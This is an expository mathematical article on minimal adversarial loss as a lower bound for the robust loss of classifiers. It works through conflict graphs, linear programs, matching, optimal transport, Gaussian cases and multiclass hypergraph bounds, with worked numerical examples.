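# Minimal adversarial loss as a guide to how robust a classifier can be trained to be

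## What minimal adversarial loss is and what it is asked to predict

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a class, such as "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and it also occurs outside image benchmarks. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) lists stickers that mislead stop-sign recognition, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, inaudible voice commands, and jailbreaks of large language models.

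Defences followed, but stronger attacks broke most of them (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019, *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*). *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the result as an arms race between attackers and defenders. This makes a good score hard to interpret. A classifier that still labels 70% of its test images correctly under attack may be robust on those images, or it may not have faced a strong enough attack yet. Even if the 70% is real, it could be a poor result or close to the best achievable on that data.

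Minimal adversarial loss is the lowest loss that any classifier could have under attack, for given data and a given limit on the attacker. Researchers can compute or bound it for a finite dataset without training a network or running an attack. Trained networks have much higher loss under attack than this minimum, and researchers disagree about what the difference means for the people who train them.

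### Attacker, budget and loss

The attacker in this setting acts at test time. They receive an example x with true label y, change it to x̃, and hand x̃ to the classifier. They cannot touch the training data or change the label. There has to be some limit on the change, since an attacker free to swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would always win. The adversarial budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of pixel values; the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The neighbourhood of x is the set of inputs the attacker can reach within the budget:

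N(x) = { x̃ : d(x, x̃) ≤ ε }

The robust loss of a classifier f is its expected loss when the attacker picks the worst input in each neighbourhood:

R(f) = E [ sup over x̃ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x̃), y) ]

Here E averages over the examples (x, y), and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. With 0-1 loss, the penalty is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so robust loss is one minus robust accuracy. An example counts as correct only if the classifier gives the right class at every point of its neighbourhood.

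A hard classifier outputs one class. A soft classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its 0-1 loss is one minus the probability of the true class, which is the chance of error when an answer is drawn at random from those probabilities. Neural networks are soft classifiers, but developers usually train them on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, because 0-1 loss is not differentiable. A figure for robust loss, or for its minimum, therefore means little unless the loss function ℓ is specified.

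Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, directly seeks the network parameters θ that give the lowest robust loss, R(f_θ). In each training step, an attack searches the neighbourhood of each training image for an input with high loss, and an optimiser then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the inputs found. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which starts at a random point in the neighbourhood, moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest, returns to the nearest permitted point if the move exceeds the budget, and repeats. TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training, also uses the network's own predictions as soft labels. The search may miss the worst input, and the optimiser may settle far from the best θ, because the problem is not convex.

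The robust loss of the finished network is also hard to measure. An attack shows only that the robust loss is at least the share of images the network misclassifies under that attack, which is why Bhagoji and colleagues describe their own measurements of trained networks as lower bounds. A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the correct class throughout a neighbourhood, so the share of images without a certificate is an upper bound on the robust loss. But developers can typically obtain certificates only for small budgets, as Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023) point out in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*.

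### The lowest loss any classifier could have

Now let f range over every measurable function from inputs to class probabilities. Measurability is a technical condition that rules out functions too irregular to have a well-defined expected loss. The networks people use meet it, and so does a giant lookup table. The minimal adversarial loss is

R* = inf over all measurable f of R(f)

Many papers call minimal adversarial loss the optimal loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) calls a classifier that attains it an "adversarial Bayes classifier". The name comes from the ordinary Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error on unperturbed inputs. At ε = 0, the adversarial and ordinary problems are the same, and R* is the error that remains because some inputs could belong to more than one class.

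A positive budget can raise the minimum because it makes examples collide. If two images of different classes are less than 2ε apart in ℓ2 distance, their midpoint lies in both neighbourhoods. The attacker can turn either image into that midpoint, and no hard classifier can label it correctly for both. (A soft classifier can split its probability between the two classes, but the total is still one.) The collisions form a conflict graph, which can be used to compute the minimum. If no examples of different classes collide, the minimum on that dataset is zero. A larger budget can only add collisions, and for two equally common classes R* rises until it reaches one half, the loss of a classifier that always predicts the same class.

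Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019 that some classifier attains R*, at least for two classes and under mild conditions on the neighbourhoods. The bound is therefore tight for the class of all measurable functions. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) constructs such a classifier explicitly for a finite dataset. The computation first assigns each training example the probability of correct classification that it should get. Given an input x̃, the classifier then finds the class-1 training examples that the attacker could have turned into x̃, takes the largest of their assigned probabilities as its probability for class 1, and gives the remaining probability to the other class. This classifier works by looking up labelled training examples, and Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues warn that it may not generalise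 well to test data.

Any smaller family F of classifiers has an equal or higher minimum:

inf over f in F of R(f) ≥ R*

The best member of F cannot achieve a loss below R*, because every member of F is also a measurable function and R* is the minimum over all measurable functions. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples of such restricted sets: hard classifiers, which are a subset of soft ones, and the functions that one fixed network architecture can represent. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) states the inequality for every family at once, including networks and kernel machines. R* is therefore a classifier-agnostic bound, meaning that it holds for any architecture and any training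 method.

### A floor and a target

The inequality is enough to make R* a lower bound on the robust loss of any model. If a developer reports a robust loss below the minimum for the same data, budget and loss function, the evaluation is wrong, most likely because the attack was too weak. If R* is 0.4 at some budget, there is no point in aiming for 90% robust accuracy at that budget. Bhagoji and colleagues proposed this second use in 2019, writing that the bound can help decide whether an adversarial budget is "big or small" for a dataset.

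Treating R* as a target, a loss that some trained model could get near, is a further step. On that reading, a model's gap to the minimum (its robust loss minus the minimal adversarial loss on the same data and budget) is room for improvement. Proponents often lean toward this reading. Dai and colleagues say that the optimal loss lets practitioners "measure progress for defenses and step away from the attack-defense arms race". They find a network with a robust loss of about 0.6 at a budget where the minimum is close to zero, and take this as a sign that considerable progress remains to be made. García Trillos and García Trillos call the bound a useful benchmark for training. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) had already offered "informative baselines to the maximal achievable robustness", although its bounds rest on the assumption that a smooth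 generative model produced the data.

Part of the appeal of R* is that it does not change when somebody invents a better attack. But the trained network's robust loss, which is compared with R*, still has to be estimated with an attack or a certificate. An attack underestimates the gap between the two by an unknown amount.

The more serious objection is that there is no guarantee that any realisable class of models can attain R*, or even come close. Bhagoji and colleagues, who helped to develop the bounds, write at the start of their 2023 paper that existing bounds "do not account for specific models used in practice". They found that fixing the first layers of a small network can raise the minimum, because those layers map different inputs to the same internal features and so create collisions that were absent from the original images. Kim and Kwon call the problem over all measurable classifiers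 a "toy model" of adversarial training, which researchers adopted because it is more tractable than the problem over neural networks. R* is still a valid lower bound on the loss, but a minimum of zero is compatible with every trainable network doing badly, so a case for R* as a target has to give some reason to think that trainable networks can approach it.

### Splitting up the loss of a trained network

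One can make the disagreement more precise by splitting a trained network's loss on unseen data into parts. The sample minimum is R* computed on the training set. Then

test robust loss = sample minimum + expressiveness gap + optimisation gap + generalisation gap

- The **expressiveness gap** is the lowest robust loss that any model in the chosen class could have on the training set, minus the sample minimum. The class might be all possible weights of one architecture.
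- The **optimisation gap** is the robust loss of the network that training actually produced, again on the training set, minus that of the best model in the class.
- The **generalisation gap** is the trained network's robust loss on test data minus its robust loss on the training set.

The equation holds as long as the loss function and the budget stay the same throughout, because each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. The expressiveness and optimisation gaps cannot be negative. One would normally expect the generalisation gap to be positive, but an easy test set, for instance, can make it negative.

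Suppose that a developer trains a network on two classes of images at a fixed budget and uses 0-1 loss. The sample minimum is 0.04, and the network's robust loss is 0.25 on the training set and 0.40 on test data. The training loss is therefore 0.21 above the minimum. The developer could compute or estimate all of these figures, but not the loss of the best model in the model class. The table shows two values that loss might have.

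| Invented figures | Best model in class at 0.10 | Best model in class at 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample minimum | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expressiveness gap | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Optimisation gap | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Test robust loss | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the best model in the class has a loss of 0.10, better training of the same architecture could remove up to 15 percentage points of robust loss on the training set. If it has a loss of 0.24, better training could remove at most one point, and the developer should look for a different architecture. The measurements are the same in both cases. Dai and colleagues say the gaps they found may likewise come from the expressiveness of the model class or from problems with optimisation. An older paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, 2015), supports the first explanation. It derived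 limits for linear and quadratic classifiers and suggested that adversarial instability comes from classifiers that are too inflexible for the difficulty of the task. This explanation may or may not apply to large networks.

The example also treats 0.25 and 0.40 as exact. In practice, both would probably be estimated with an attack, and a stronger attack could raise them without changing the sample minimum of 0.04.

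The population minimum, which is R* for the distribution that the images came from, can be higher than the sample minimum because a finite training set may miss collisions that exist in the distribution. If the population minimum were 0.09 here, no classifier could have an expected robust loss below 0.09 on new images, whatever its architecture or training. A developer who took the sample minimum as a target would then be aiming for 96% robust accuracy when at most 91% is possible.

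## Computing the minimum for two classes

If the neighbourhoods of a positive and a negative example overlap, no hard classifier can get both right under attack, and a soft classifier can only divide its probability between the two classes. With two classes and a finite dataset, these overlaps are the only obstacle to robust classification, so the minimal adversarial loss can be computed exactly from the overlapping pairs and the weight of each example.

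### The conflict graph and its linear program

The conflict graph has one vertex for each example, and an edge joins a positive example to a negative one if their neighbourhoods overlap. When a norm defines the budget, those are the pairs at most 2ε apart. Two examples of the same class have no edge between them, because a classifier can assign their label to every input in both neighbourhoods. Every edge therefore runs between the two classes, which makes the graph bipartite.

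Let p_v be the weight of example v, which is 1/n in a dataset of n equally weighted examples. For a soft classifier f, let q_v be the lowest probability that f gives to the true class of v anywhere in N(v). The attacker picks the point where f does worst, so the robust 0-1 loss of f is one minus the weighted sum of the q_v. In their 2021 paper, Bhagoji and colleagues turned the search for the best classifier into a choice of these numbers:

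maximise p·q = Σ p_v q_v

subject to 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1 for every example v, and q_u + q_v ≤ 1 for every edge (u, v)

The minimal adversarial loss is one minus the maximum. The condition q_v ≤ 1 matters only for examples without edges. Because the objective and the constraints are all linear, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. (Their paper mainly concerns cross-entropy, which changes the objective but not the constraints.)

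The program gives the right answer only if its constraints allow exactly the values of q that classifiers can achieve. Every classifier satisfies the constraints because, at a shared input x̃, q_u is at most the probability of the positive class, q_v is at most the probability of the negative class, and those two probabilities add up to one.

Conversely, the lookup classifier described earlier achieves any q that satisfies the constraints. At x̃, it gives the positive class a probability equal to the largest q_u among the positive examples that could have become x̃, or zero if there are none. A positive example u gets at least q_u everywhere in its neighbourhood, because u is one of the candidates. For a negative example v and a point x̃ in N(v), the negative class has probability 1 if no positive example reaches x̃. Otherwise the positive class has probability q_u for some u that shares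 an edge with v, so the negative class has probability 1 − q_u, which is at least q_v by the edge constraint. The classifier built from the best q therefore attains the minimum.

Hedging never lowers the minimum 0-1 loss in the two-class case. For any q that satisfies the constraints, we can draw a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then keep each positive example u with q_u ≥ t and each negative example v with q_v > 1 − t. Each example is kept with probability equal to its q, so the expected weight of the kept examples is p·q. The q values of a kept positive example and a kept negative example add up to more than 1, so the two cannot share an edge. At least one threshold must therefore leave a conflict-free set with weight p·q or more, and a hard classifier can classify every example in that set correctly. The argument depends on having only two groups of vertices, so it fails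 with three or more classes.

### Matching

A matching is a set of edges in which no two share a vertex, which here means a set of conflicting pairs with no example in more than one pair. A hard classifier gets at most one example right in each pair. If the dataset has n equally weighted examples and a matching has m pairs, every classifier has a robust loss of at least m/n. The largest matching gives the best bound of this kind.

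The bound is also attainable, by a classical result on bipartite graphs, the König–Egerváry theorem. It equates the size of the largest matching with the smallest number of vertices that together touch every edge. If a classifier gives up on the examples at those vertices, no conflicts remain among the others, and it can get all of them right. So for equally weighted examples

R* = (number of pairs in the largest matching) / n

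When the vertices have unequal weights, each pair gets a weight instead of counting as one, and the weights of the pairs containing any vertex v can add up to at most p_v. The minimal loss is then the largest total weight the pairs can have.

This makes a claimed minimum easy to check. The matching proves that no classifier can have a lower loss, so it only remains to exhibit a classifier that achieves it.

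### Six points on a line

In this example, the positive examples are at 0, 1 and 5 and the negative examples are at 2, 3 and 9, each with weight 1/6. The distances between them determine the conflict graph at every budget.

| Distance | Negative at 2 | Negative at 3 | Negative at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive at 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Positive at 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Positive at 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

At ε = 0.4, examples collide if they are at most 0.8 apart. No pair is that close, so the minimum is 0. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can move both 1 and 2 to 1.5. The only edge joins these two examples, so the largest matching has one pair and the minimum is 1/6.

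At ε = 1, every pair at distance 2 or less collides, which gives four edges: 0–2, 1–2, 1–3 and 5–3. The example at 9 has no edge. One largest matching consists of 0–2 and 1–3. Adding a third edge is impossible because every edge touches 2 or 3. The minimum is therefore 2/6, or 1/3.

An optimal classifier lets the attacker succeed on the negatives at 2 and 3. In the linear program, q = 0 for these two examples and q = 1 for those at 0, 1, 5 and 9. The construction above turns these values into a classifier that labels points from −1 to 2 and from 4 to 6 as positive, and all other points as negative. A simpler rule, which labels points below 7 as positive and the rest as negative, has the same loss. The attacker can move the example at 5 no higher than 6 and the example at 9 no lower than 8, so neither crosses the cut-off. A soft classifier with q = 1/2 on the five connected examples would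 have a loss of 2.5/6, or about 0.42.

### Optimal transport

A conflict graph needs a finite list of examples. For continuous distributions, Bhagoji and colleagues obtained the corresponding result in 2019 from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. García Trillos and García Trillos credit this approach with pioneering classifier-agnostic bounds. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much probability goes from each point of one distribution to each point of the other. Bhagoji and colleagues set the cost of moving x to x′ at 0 if the two neighbourhoods overlap and at 1 if they do not. The transport cost C between the two classes is then the smallest share of probability that any plan has to move between examples that the attacker cannot make identical. For equally likely classes, they proved that

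C = 1 − 2R*

The lower bound on the loss follows from counting. The plan can be seen as pairing positives with negatives. A hard classifier gets at most one example right in a pair that costs 0, and at most two in a pair that costs 1. On average it gets at most 1 + C right per pair, so its robust accuracy is at most (1 + C)/2 and its robust loss is at least (1 − C)/2. It is harder to show that some classifier attains this bound. Their proof uses the duality theory of optimal transport, and for finite spaces the theorem is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem again.

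In the six-point example at ε = 1, each example carries a third of the probability of its class. Moving 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 has cost 0. Moving the remaining third from 5 to 9, a distance of 4, has cost 1 per unit of probability. The total transport cost is therefore 1/3, which agrees with 1 − 2 × 1/3. Bhagoji and colleagues ran the same computation on a larger scale with image data. They took the same number of images from each class, computed the matrix of distances, replaced each entry with 1 if it exceeded 2ε and with 0 otherwise, and gave the result to a standard assignment solver.

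At ε = 0, exchanging two points adds nothing to C only if they are identical. C is then the total variation distance, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are, and the formula reduces to the usual expression for the Bayes error. The formula applies only when the classes are equally likely. If 90% of examples were positive and the classes overlapped completely, C would be 0 and the formula would give a loss of 1/2, but a classifier that always answered "positive" would have a loss of 0.1. The linear program handles unequal classes through the weights p_v.

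The minimum for the six points changes only at the budgets where the largest matching grows. The last column of the table below gives the lowest robust loss of any classifier that uses a single cut-off and assigns one label to each side.

| Budget | Pairs in largest matching | Minimal adversarial loss | Transport cost | Best single cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
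| ε = 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| ε = 2 | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

At ε = 0.4, a perfectly robust classifier exists, but it has to switch labels three times along the line. A single cut-off at 1.5 gets everything right except the positive at 5, and no other cut-off does better. This loss of 1/6 is an expressiveness gap that training cannot remove while the model has only one cut-off. At ε = 1 the gap is zero, because the collisions force even the best classifier to give up on the two negatives that would otherwise require extra switches. So even on six points, the minimum alone does not show how far a restricted class of models will fall short of it, and the shortfall need not grow with the budget.

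### Two Gaussians

The minimum has a formula for some distributions. Bhagoji and colleagues derived one for two equally likely classes with Gaussian (normal) distributions. The classes have means μ and −μ and share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely, and in which directions, examples spread around the mean.

The attacker can use a very simple strategy: subtract the same vector z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The shifted classes are again Gaussian, with means μ − z and −(μ − z). Even the best classifier for telling the shifted classes apart has an error of Q(α), where

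α = √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) )

and Q(α) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds α. The attacker wants the classes as close together as possible, so they choose the z within the budget that makes α smallest. Call that smallest value α*. No classifier can have a robust loss below Q(α*), since this strategy is available against all of them.

A linear classifier attains the bound. It computes a weighted sum w·x and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. Within the budget, the attacker can lower w·x by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm: for ℓ2 attacks this is the ordinary length of w, and for ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The classifier's robust loss is therefore

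Q( (w·μ − ε‖w‖\*) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Bhagoji and colleagues used convex duality to show that the best choice of w makes the expression in the outer brackets equal to α*. The attacker's strategy and the classifier therefore give the same value, which must be the minimum. For these distributions, considering only linear classifiers does not raise the minimum.

In one dimension, with means ±2 and unit variance, α* = 2 − ε for budgets up to 2. The optimal classifier has its cut-off at 0. Under attack, it misclassifies positive examples that start at or below ε, which is 2 − ε below their mean. The minimal loss Q(2 − ε) is 0.023 at ε = 0, 0.159 at ε = 1 and 0.5 at ε = 2. For larger budgets the minimum stays at 0.5, because a constant classifier still gets half the examples right. The cut-off at 0 does worse, with a robust loss of Q(−1) = 0.841 at ε = 3.

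In higher dimensions, the optimal linear classifier can depend on the budget. Take two independent features with unit variance and μ = (2, 0.5), and let the attacker change each feature by up to ε. At ε = 0, the best classifier uses both features and has a loss of 0.020. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can cancel the second feature's mean in each class, so the feature no longer helps distinguish the classes. The best classifier ignores it, and the minimal loss is Q(1.5), or 0.067. The original classifier would have a loss of 0.073 under this attack, but its loss on unperturbed inputs is slightly lower than the new classifier's (0.020 instead of 0.023). Bhagoji and colleagues point to this mismatch between the attacker's norm and the shape of the data as a source of features that help ordinary accuracy but are not robust. When the norm matches the covariance, the same classifier is optimal at every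 budget until the classes become indistinguishable.

### Related derivations

*Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof of the same formula. It represents a hard classifier by the closed set A of inputs that the classifier labels 1. An attacker can move any class-0 example within ε of A into A, so class-0 examples are vulnerable throughout A expanded by ε. A class-1 example is safe only if its whole ε-neighbourhood lies in A, so the safe region is A shrunk by ε. Minimising the robust loss therefore means choosing A so that the shrunk set contains as much of class 1 as possible and the expanded set as little of class 0 as possible. Strassen's theorem, an older result in probability, expresses the transport cost as a similar optimisation in which one set stays fixed and the other expands by 2ε. Pydi and Jog proved that the two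 optimisations give the same value.

They also showed that the minimum is 1/2, no better than guessing, exactly when some plan moves one class onto the other without moving any probability further than 2ε. For the six points, the longest move in the best plan is 4, from 5 to 9. For the Gaussians with means ±2, the best plan moves every point by 4. Both minima therefore reach 1/2 at ε = 2.

Another of their results covers one-dimensional Gaussians with different variances, where the best cut-offs depend on the budget ε. Suppose both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The optimal classifier assigns an input to the wider class if it is more than a distance m from 0. Their condition for m gives 1.36 at ε = 0 and 2.35 at ε = 0.5, with minimal losses of 0.339 and 0.455. Keeping the cut-offs at ±1.36 when ε = 0.5 would give a robust loss of 0.519, worse than that of a constant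 classifier. A good classifier for unperturbed inputs can therefore be a poor guide to how much robustness the data allow.

In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Elvis Dohmatob proved the lower bound for attackers defined by any closed set of pairs of inputs that they may swap. This definition includes the neighbourhoods of Bhagoji and colleagues, which already covered attacks that can't be described by a distance, such as erasing pixels. To compute the bound from samples, Dohmatob adapted a matching algorithm that Harel and Mannor had designed for statistical tests. Dohmatob writes ε for the largest distance between two examples that collide, while the other papers write 2ε.

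Some of these bounds need only summary facts about the data. Suppose that the centres of the two classes are a distance D apart, and that at most a share α(t) of each class lies further than t from its centre. Two examples within t of their own centres are at most D + 2t apart, so they collide once ε reaches D/2 + t. In the notation used here, Dohmatob's result is that, for budgets of at least D/2,

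R* ≥ 1/2 − α(ε − D/2)

For the one-dimensional Gaussians with means ±2, the true minimum is 0.5 at both ε = 2 and ε = 4. This bound gives at least 0.454 at ε = 4 but nothing useful at ε = 2. Dohmatob, and Pydi and Jog, also derived bounds from Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move on average. These can be even weaker. For the same Gaussians at ε = 1, the Wasserstein bound is negative, while the true minimum is 0.159. Pydi and Jog think such bounds are often too loose for practical use, and computed the transport cost directly.

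Dohmatob also suggests that practitioners train in the ordinary way on data altered by an attack, instead of using adversarial training, because the optimal matching gives the attacker a fixed plan that works against every classifier. The plan is to move both members of each pair to a point they share. This advice does not follow from the formulas. The plan gives the correct value of the minimum, but a classifier that is optimal against it can still be far from robust. In the six-point example at ε = 1, the plan moves 0 and 2 to 1, moves 1 and 3 to 2, and leaves 5 and 9 alone. Any classifier that labels 5 and 9 correctly has an ordinary loss of 1/3 on the altered data, which is the lowest possible. One such classifier labels points positive up to 1, negative between 1 and 4, positive from 4 to 7, and negative beyond 7. Against an attacker who can respond to it, this classifier gets the examples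 at 1, 2 and 3 wrong, so its robust loss is 1/2.

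## Several classes and other loss functions

With three or more classes, the overlapping pairs no longer determine the minimal adversarial loss. Three examples of different classes may overlap only in pairs, or the attacker may be able to turn all three into the same input, which is worse for the classifier. The soft classifier with the lowest robust cross-entropy, the usual training loss for networks, can differ from the one with the lowest robust 0-1 loss.

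### The conflict hypergraph

Dai and colleagues replaced the conflict graph with a conflict hypergraph, in which an edge can join more than two vertices. The vertices are still the examples. A set of examples forms a hyperedge if its members all belong to different classes and the attacker can change each of them into the same input. With K classes, a hyperedge has at most K members, and every subset of a hyperedge is also a hyperedge.

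The two-class linear program carries over, with p_v and q_v defined as before and one constraint for every hyperedge:

maximise Σ p_v q_v

subject to q_v ≥ 0 for every example v, and Σ q_v ≤ 1 over the members of every hyperedge

The minimal adversarial loss is again one minus the maximum. A single example counts as a hyperedge, so each q_v is at most 1. The two-class proof needs only a small change. At an input x̃, the lookup classifier now assigns each class a probability equal to the largest q among the examples of that class that the attacker could have turned into x̃. The examples that supply these values form a hyperedge, so the values add up to at most 1, and any leftover probability can go to any class.

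Suppose three equally likely examples, one per class, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.8, and an attacker can move each one by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. When ε is below 0.9, no neighbourhoods overlap and the minimum loss is 0. At ε = 1, every pair of neighbourhoods overlaps, but no input lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is 1.8/√3 ≈ 1.04 from each corner. Adding up the three pair constraints shows that the q values sum to at most 3/2, and q = 1/2 for every example reaches that limit. The minimum is therefore 1/2, which a classifier attains by splitting its probability evenly between the two classes that could have produced the input. A hard classifier can get only one of the three examples right, so its loss is at least 2/3. At ε = 1.05, the attacker can move all three examples to the centre, so the q values sum to at most 1 and the minimum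 is 2/3 for soft classifiers as well.

The attacker solves a covering problem by assigning weights to the hyperedges so that those containing each vertex v have a total weight of at least p_v. The smallest possible total over all hyperedges is the best robust accuracy. In the triangle at ε = 1, the best covering puts a weight of 1/6 on each pair, which corresponds to an attacker who moves each example to one of its two shared midpoints at random. At ε = 1.05, the best covering puts a weight of 1/3 on the triple.

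If the classes are not equally likely, the best robust accuracy at ε = 1 is the larger of 1/2 and the probability of the most common class. At ε = 1.05 it is the probability of the most common class. Both expressions are accuracies, although Dai and colleagues present them as the optimal loss. For three equally likely examples that all overlap, their expression gives 1/3, while the loss is 2/3. Their general linear program does not contain this error.

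Small movements of the data can change the minimum abruptly. Kim and Kwon give a three-class case in which the attacker can only just bring all three examples to one point. If one example moves even slightly farther away, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the other two, and the minimum drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

For an ℓ2 attacker, examples of different classes form a hyperedge if they all fit into a ball of radius ε. Dai and colleagues check this from the distances between examples, without working in the high-dimensional image space. If D is the matrix of squared distances between three points, the circle through them has radius

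r = 1 / √(2 · 1ᵀD⁻¹1)

where 1 is the vector of ones. If the triangle has an obtuse angle, the smallest ball is centred on the midpoint of the longest side instead, and all three examples overlap as soon as the furthest pair does. The equilateral triangle is the most favourable case for the classifier, and even there a budget about 15% above the one at which the pairs overlap is enough for the triple. An ℓ∞ attacker needs no extra budget at all. Their neighbourhoods are cubes with parallel sides, and such cubes always have a common point if every two of them overlap.

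### Hard classifiers

A hard classifier gets a set of examples right under attack only if no two of them conflict. Graph theorists call a set with no conflicting pairs an independent set, and the best hard classifier corresponds to the heaviest one. Hyperedges with three or more members add no restriction, since any two of their members already conflict. The linear program finds the heaviest independent set when there are two classes, where hedging never helps, but it can fail to find it when there are three. In the triangle at ε = 1, for example, the only optimal solution is q = 1/2 for every example.

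Finding the heaviest independent set in a general graph is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Finding the best hard classifier is already this difficult with three classes. Any graph whose vertices are coloured with three colours, with no edge between vertices of the same colour, can be turned into a classification problem. The colours are the classes, and the neighbourhood of each vertex contains one private input and one input for each of its edges, shared with the vertex at the other end. A method for finding the best hard classifier would then find the largest independent set in the graph, which is still NP-hard for three-coloured graphs.

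The soft minimum is a linear program, which solvers can handle in time polynomial in its size, but that size may be enormous. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images per class. There are about 10³⁷ ways to choose at most one image from each class, and each resulting set could be a hyperedge.

### Cheaper bounds

Dai and colleagues therefore bounded the minimum loss from above and below. Their first method keeps only hyperedges with at most m members. This drops constraints, which can only raise the maximum accuracy, so the resulting loss is a lower bound. It is also the exact minimum loss in a game that is easier for the classifier, which receives a list of m classes that includes the true one. The attacker chooses the list after seeing the example.

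Another lower bound uses the minimum two-class loss for every pair of classes. If the classes are equally likely, the bound is the highest average loss that can be obtained by pairing them up, where a class can be split between several partners. This corresponds to a weaker attacker, who has to choose the second class on the list before seeing the image. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pairs 4–9 and 7–9 had much higher losses than the others at ε = 3. The digit 9 cannot be fully paired with both 4 and 7, so the bound misses some conflicts. Dai and colleagues found this bound much looser than the truncated ones.

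The upper bound generalises the Caro–Wei theorem on independent sets. The proof puts the examples in random order and keeps each one that comes before all the examples it conflicts with. No two of the kept examples conflict, so a hard classifier can classify them all correctly. An example with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1). Summing these probabilities gives the expected number of kept examples, and some order must keep at least that many. In the weighted version, examples with larger weights tend to come earlier. Dai and colleagues used the q values from the edges-only program as weights.

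The table shows the results of applying these methods to the triangle and lists the times Dai and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at ε = 4 on ten processors.

| Method | Type of bound | Triangle, ε = 1 | Triangle, ε = 1.05 | CIFAR-10 run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges only | Lower | 1/2 | 1/2 | 188 s |
| Up to triples | Lower | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10,414 s |
| Up to quadruples | Lower | 1/2 | 2/3 | Over a day |
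| Pairs of classes | Lower | 1/2 | 1/2 | 328 s |
| Caro–Wei | Upper | 2/3 | 2/3 | 192 s |

The run with quadruples had not finished after a day. Dai and colleagues call the class-pair bound the most efficient, but at this budget it took longer than the edges-only bound. They ran the class pairs one after another, though the pairs could run in parallel.

In the triangle, the edges-only bound is 1/2 and the Caro–Wei bound is 2/3 at both budgets, so neither bound differs between the two cases. On the full ten-class training sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the lower and upper bounds were nearly equal at small budgets. At ε = 3 on CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues found about 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples, none of which changed the lower bound. In their three-class problems, triples made a difference only once the loss exceeded about 0.4.

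This is partly because the edges-only program always has an optimal solution in which every q is 0, 1/2 or 1. Such a solution can violate a larger hyperedge's constraint only if at least three of the hyperedge's members have q = 1/2. If no hyperedge has three such members, the edges-only value is the exact minimum. If no example has q = 1/2, a hard classifier also attains the minimum, and the Caro–Wei bound gives the same number. Dai and colleagues found many examples with q near 1/2 only at larger budgets, and even then few of these examples belonged to triples that shared an input.

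The upper bound starts to rise sharply at about ε = 3 on MNIST and ε = 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Beyond those budgets, the true minimum could lie anywhere in a wide range between the bounds. These experiments used only ℓ2 attackers. Under ℓ∞, any three examples that conflict pairwise form a hyperedge, so truncation could matter more.

### Transport between several classes

Optimal transport leads to the same minimum. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) derives a version that couples as many distributions as there are classes and applies to continuous distributions as well as finite datasets. The attacker moves probability by at most ε to make the classes overlap. The best classifier against a known attack chooses the class with the most probability at each point. Its accuracy is the sum of these largest amounts,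 so the attacker tries to minimize that sum. In the triangle at ε = 1, the attacker can put 1/6 from each of two classes at every midpoint. The largest amounts at the three midpoints then add up to 1/2, which is the best robust accuracy.

Transport problems with many distributions are NP-hard in general. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, observed that small budgets rule out most combinations of examples. Their algorithms build up the possible combinations from single examples and stop at a chosen number of classes L. They also bounded the loss that this truncation misses:

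error ≤ Σ over k > L of (k/L − 1) m_k

where m_k is the total weight that an optimal attack puts on hyperedges with k members. The proof replaces each large hyperedge with its subsets of size L and adjusts the weights so that they still cover every example. In the triangle at ε = 1.05, m₃ = 1/3 and L = 2, so the bound is 1/6, exactly the difference between 2/3 and 1/2. The formula requires the optimal attack without truncation, so it explains why truncation often costs little but cannot certify a particular computation in advance.

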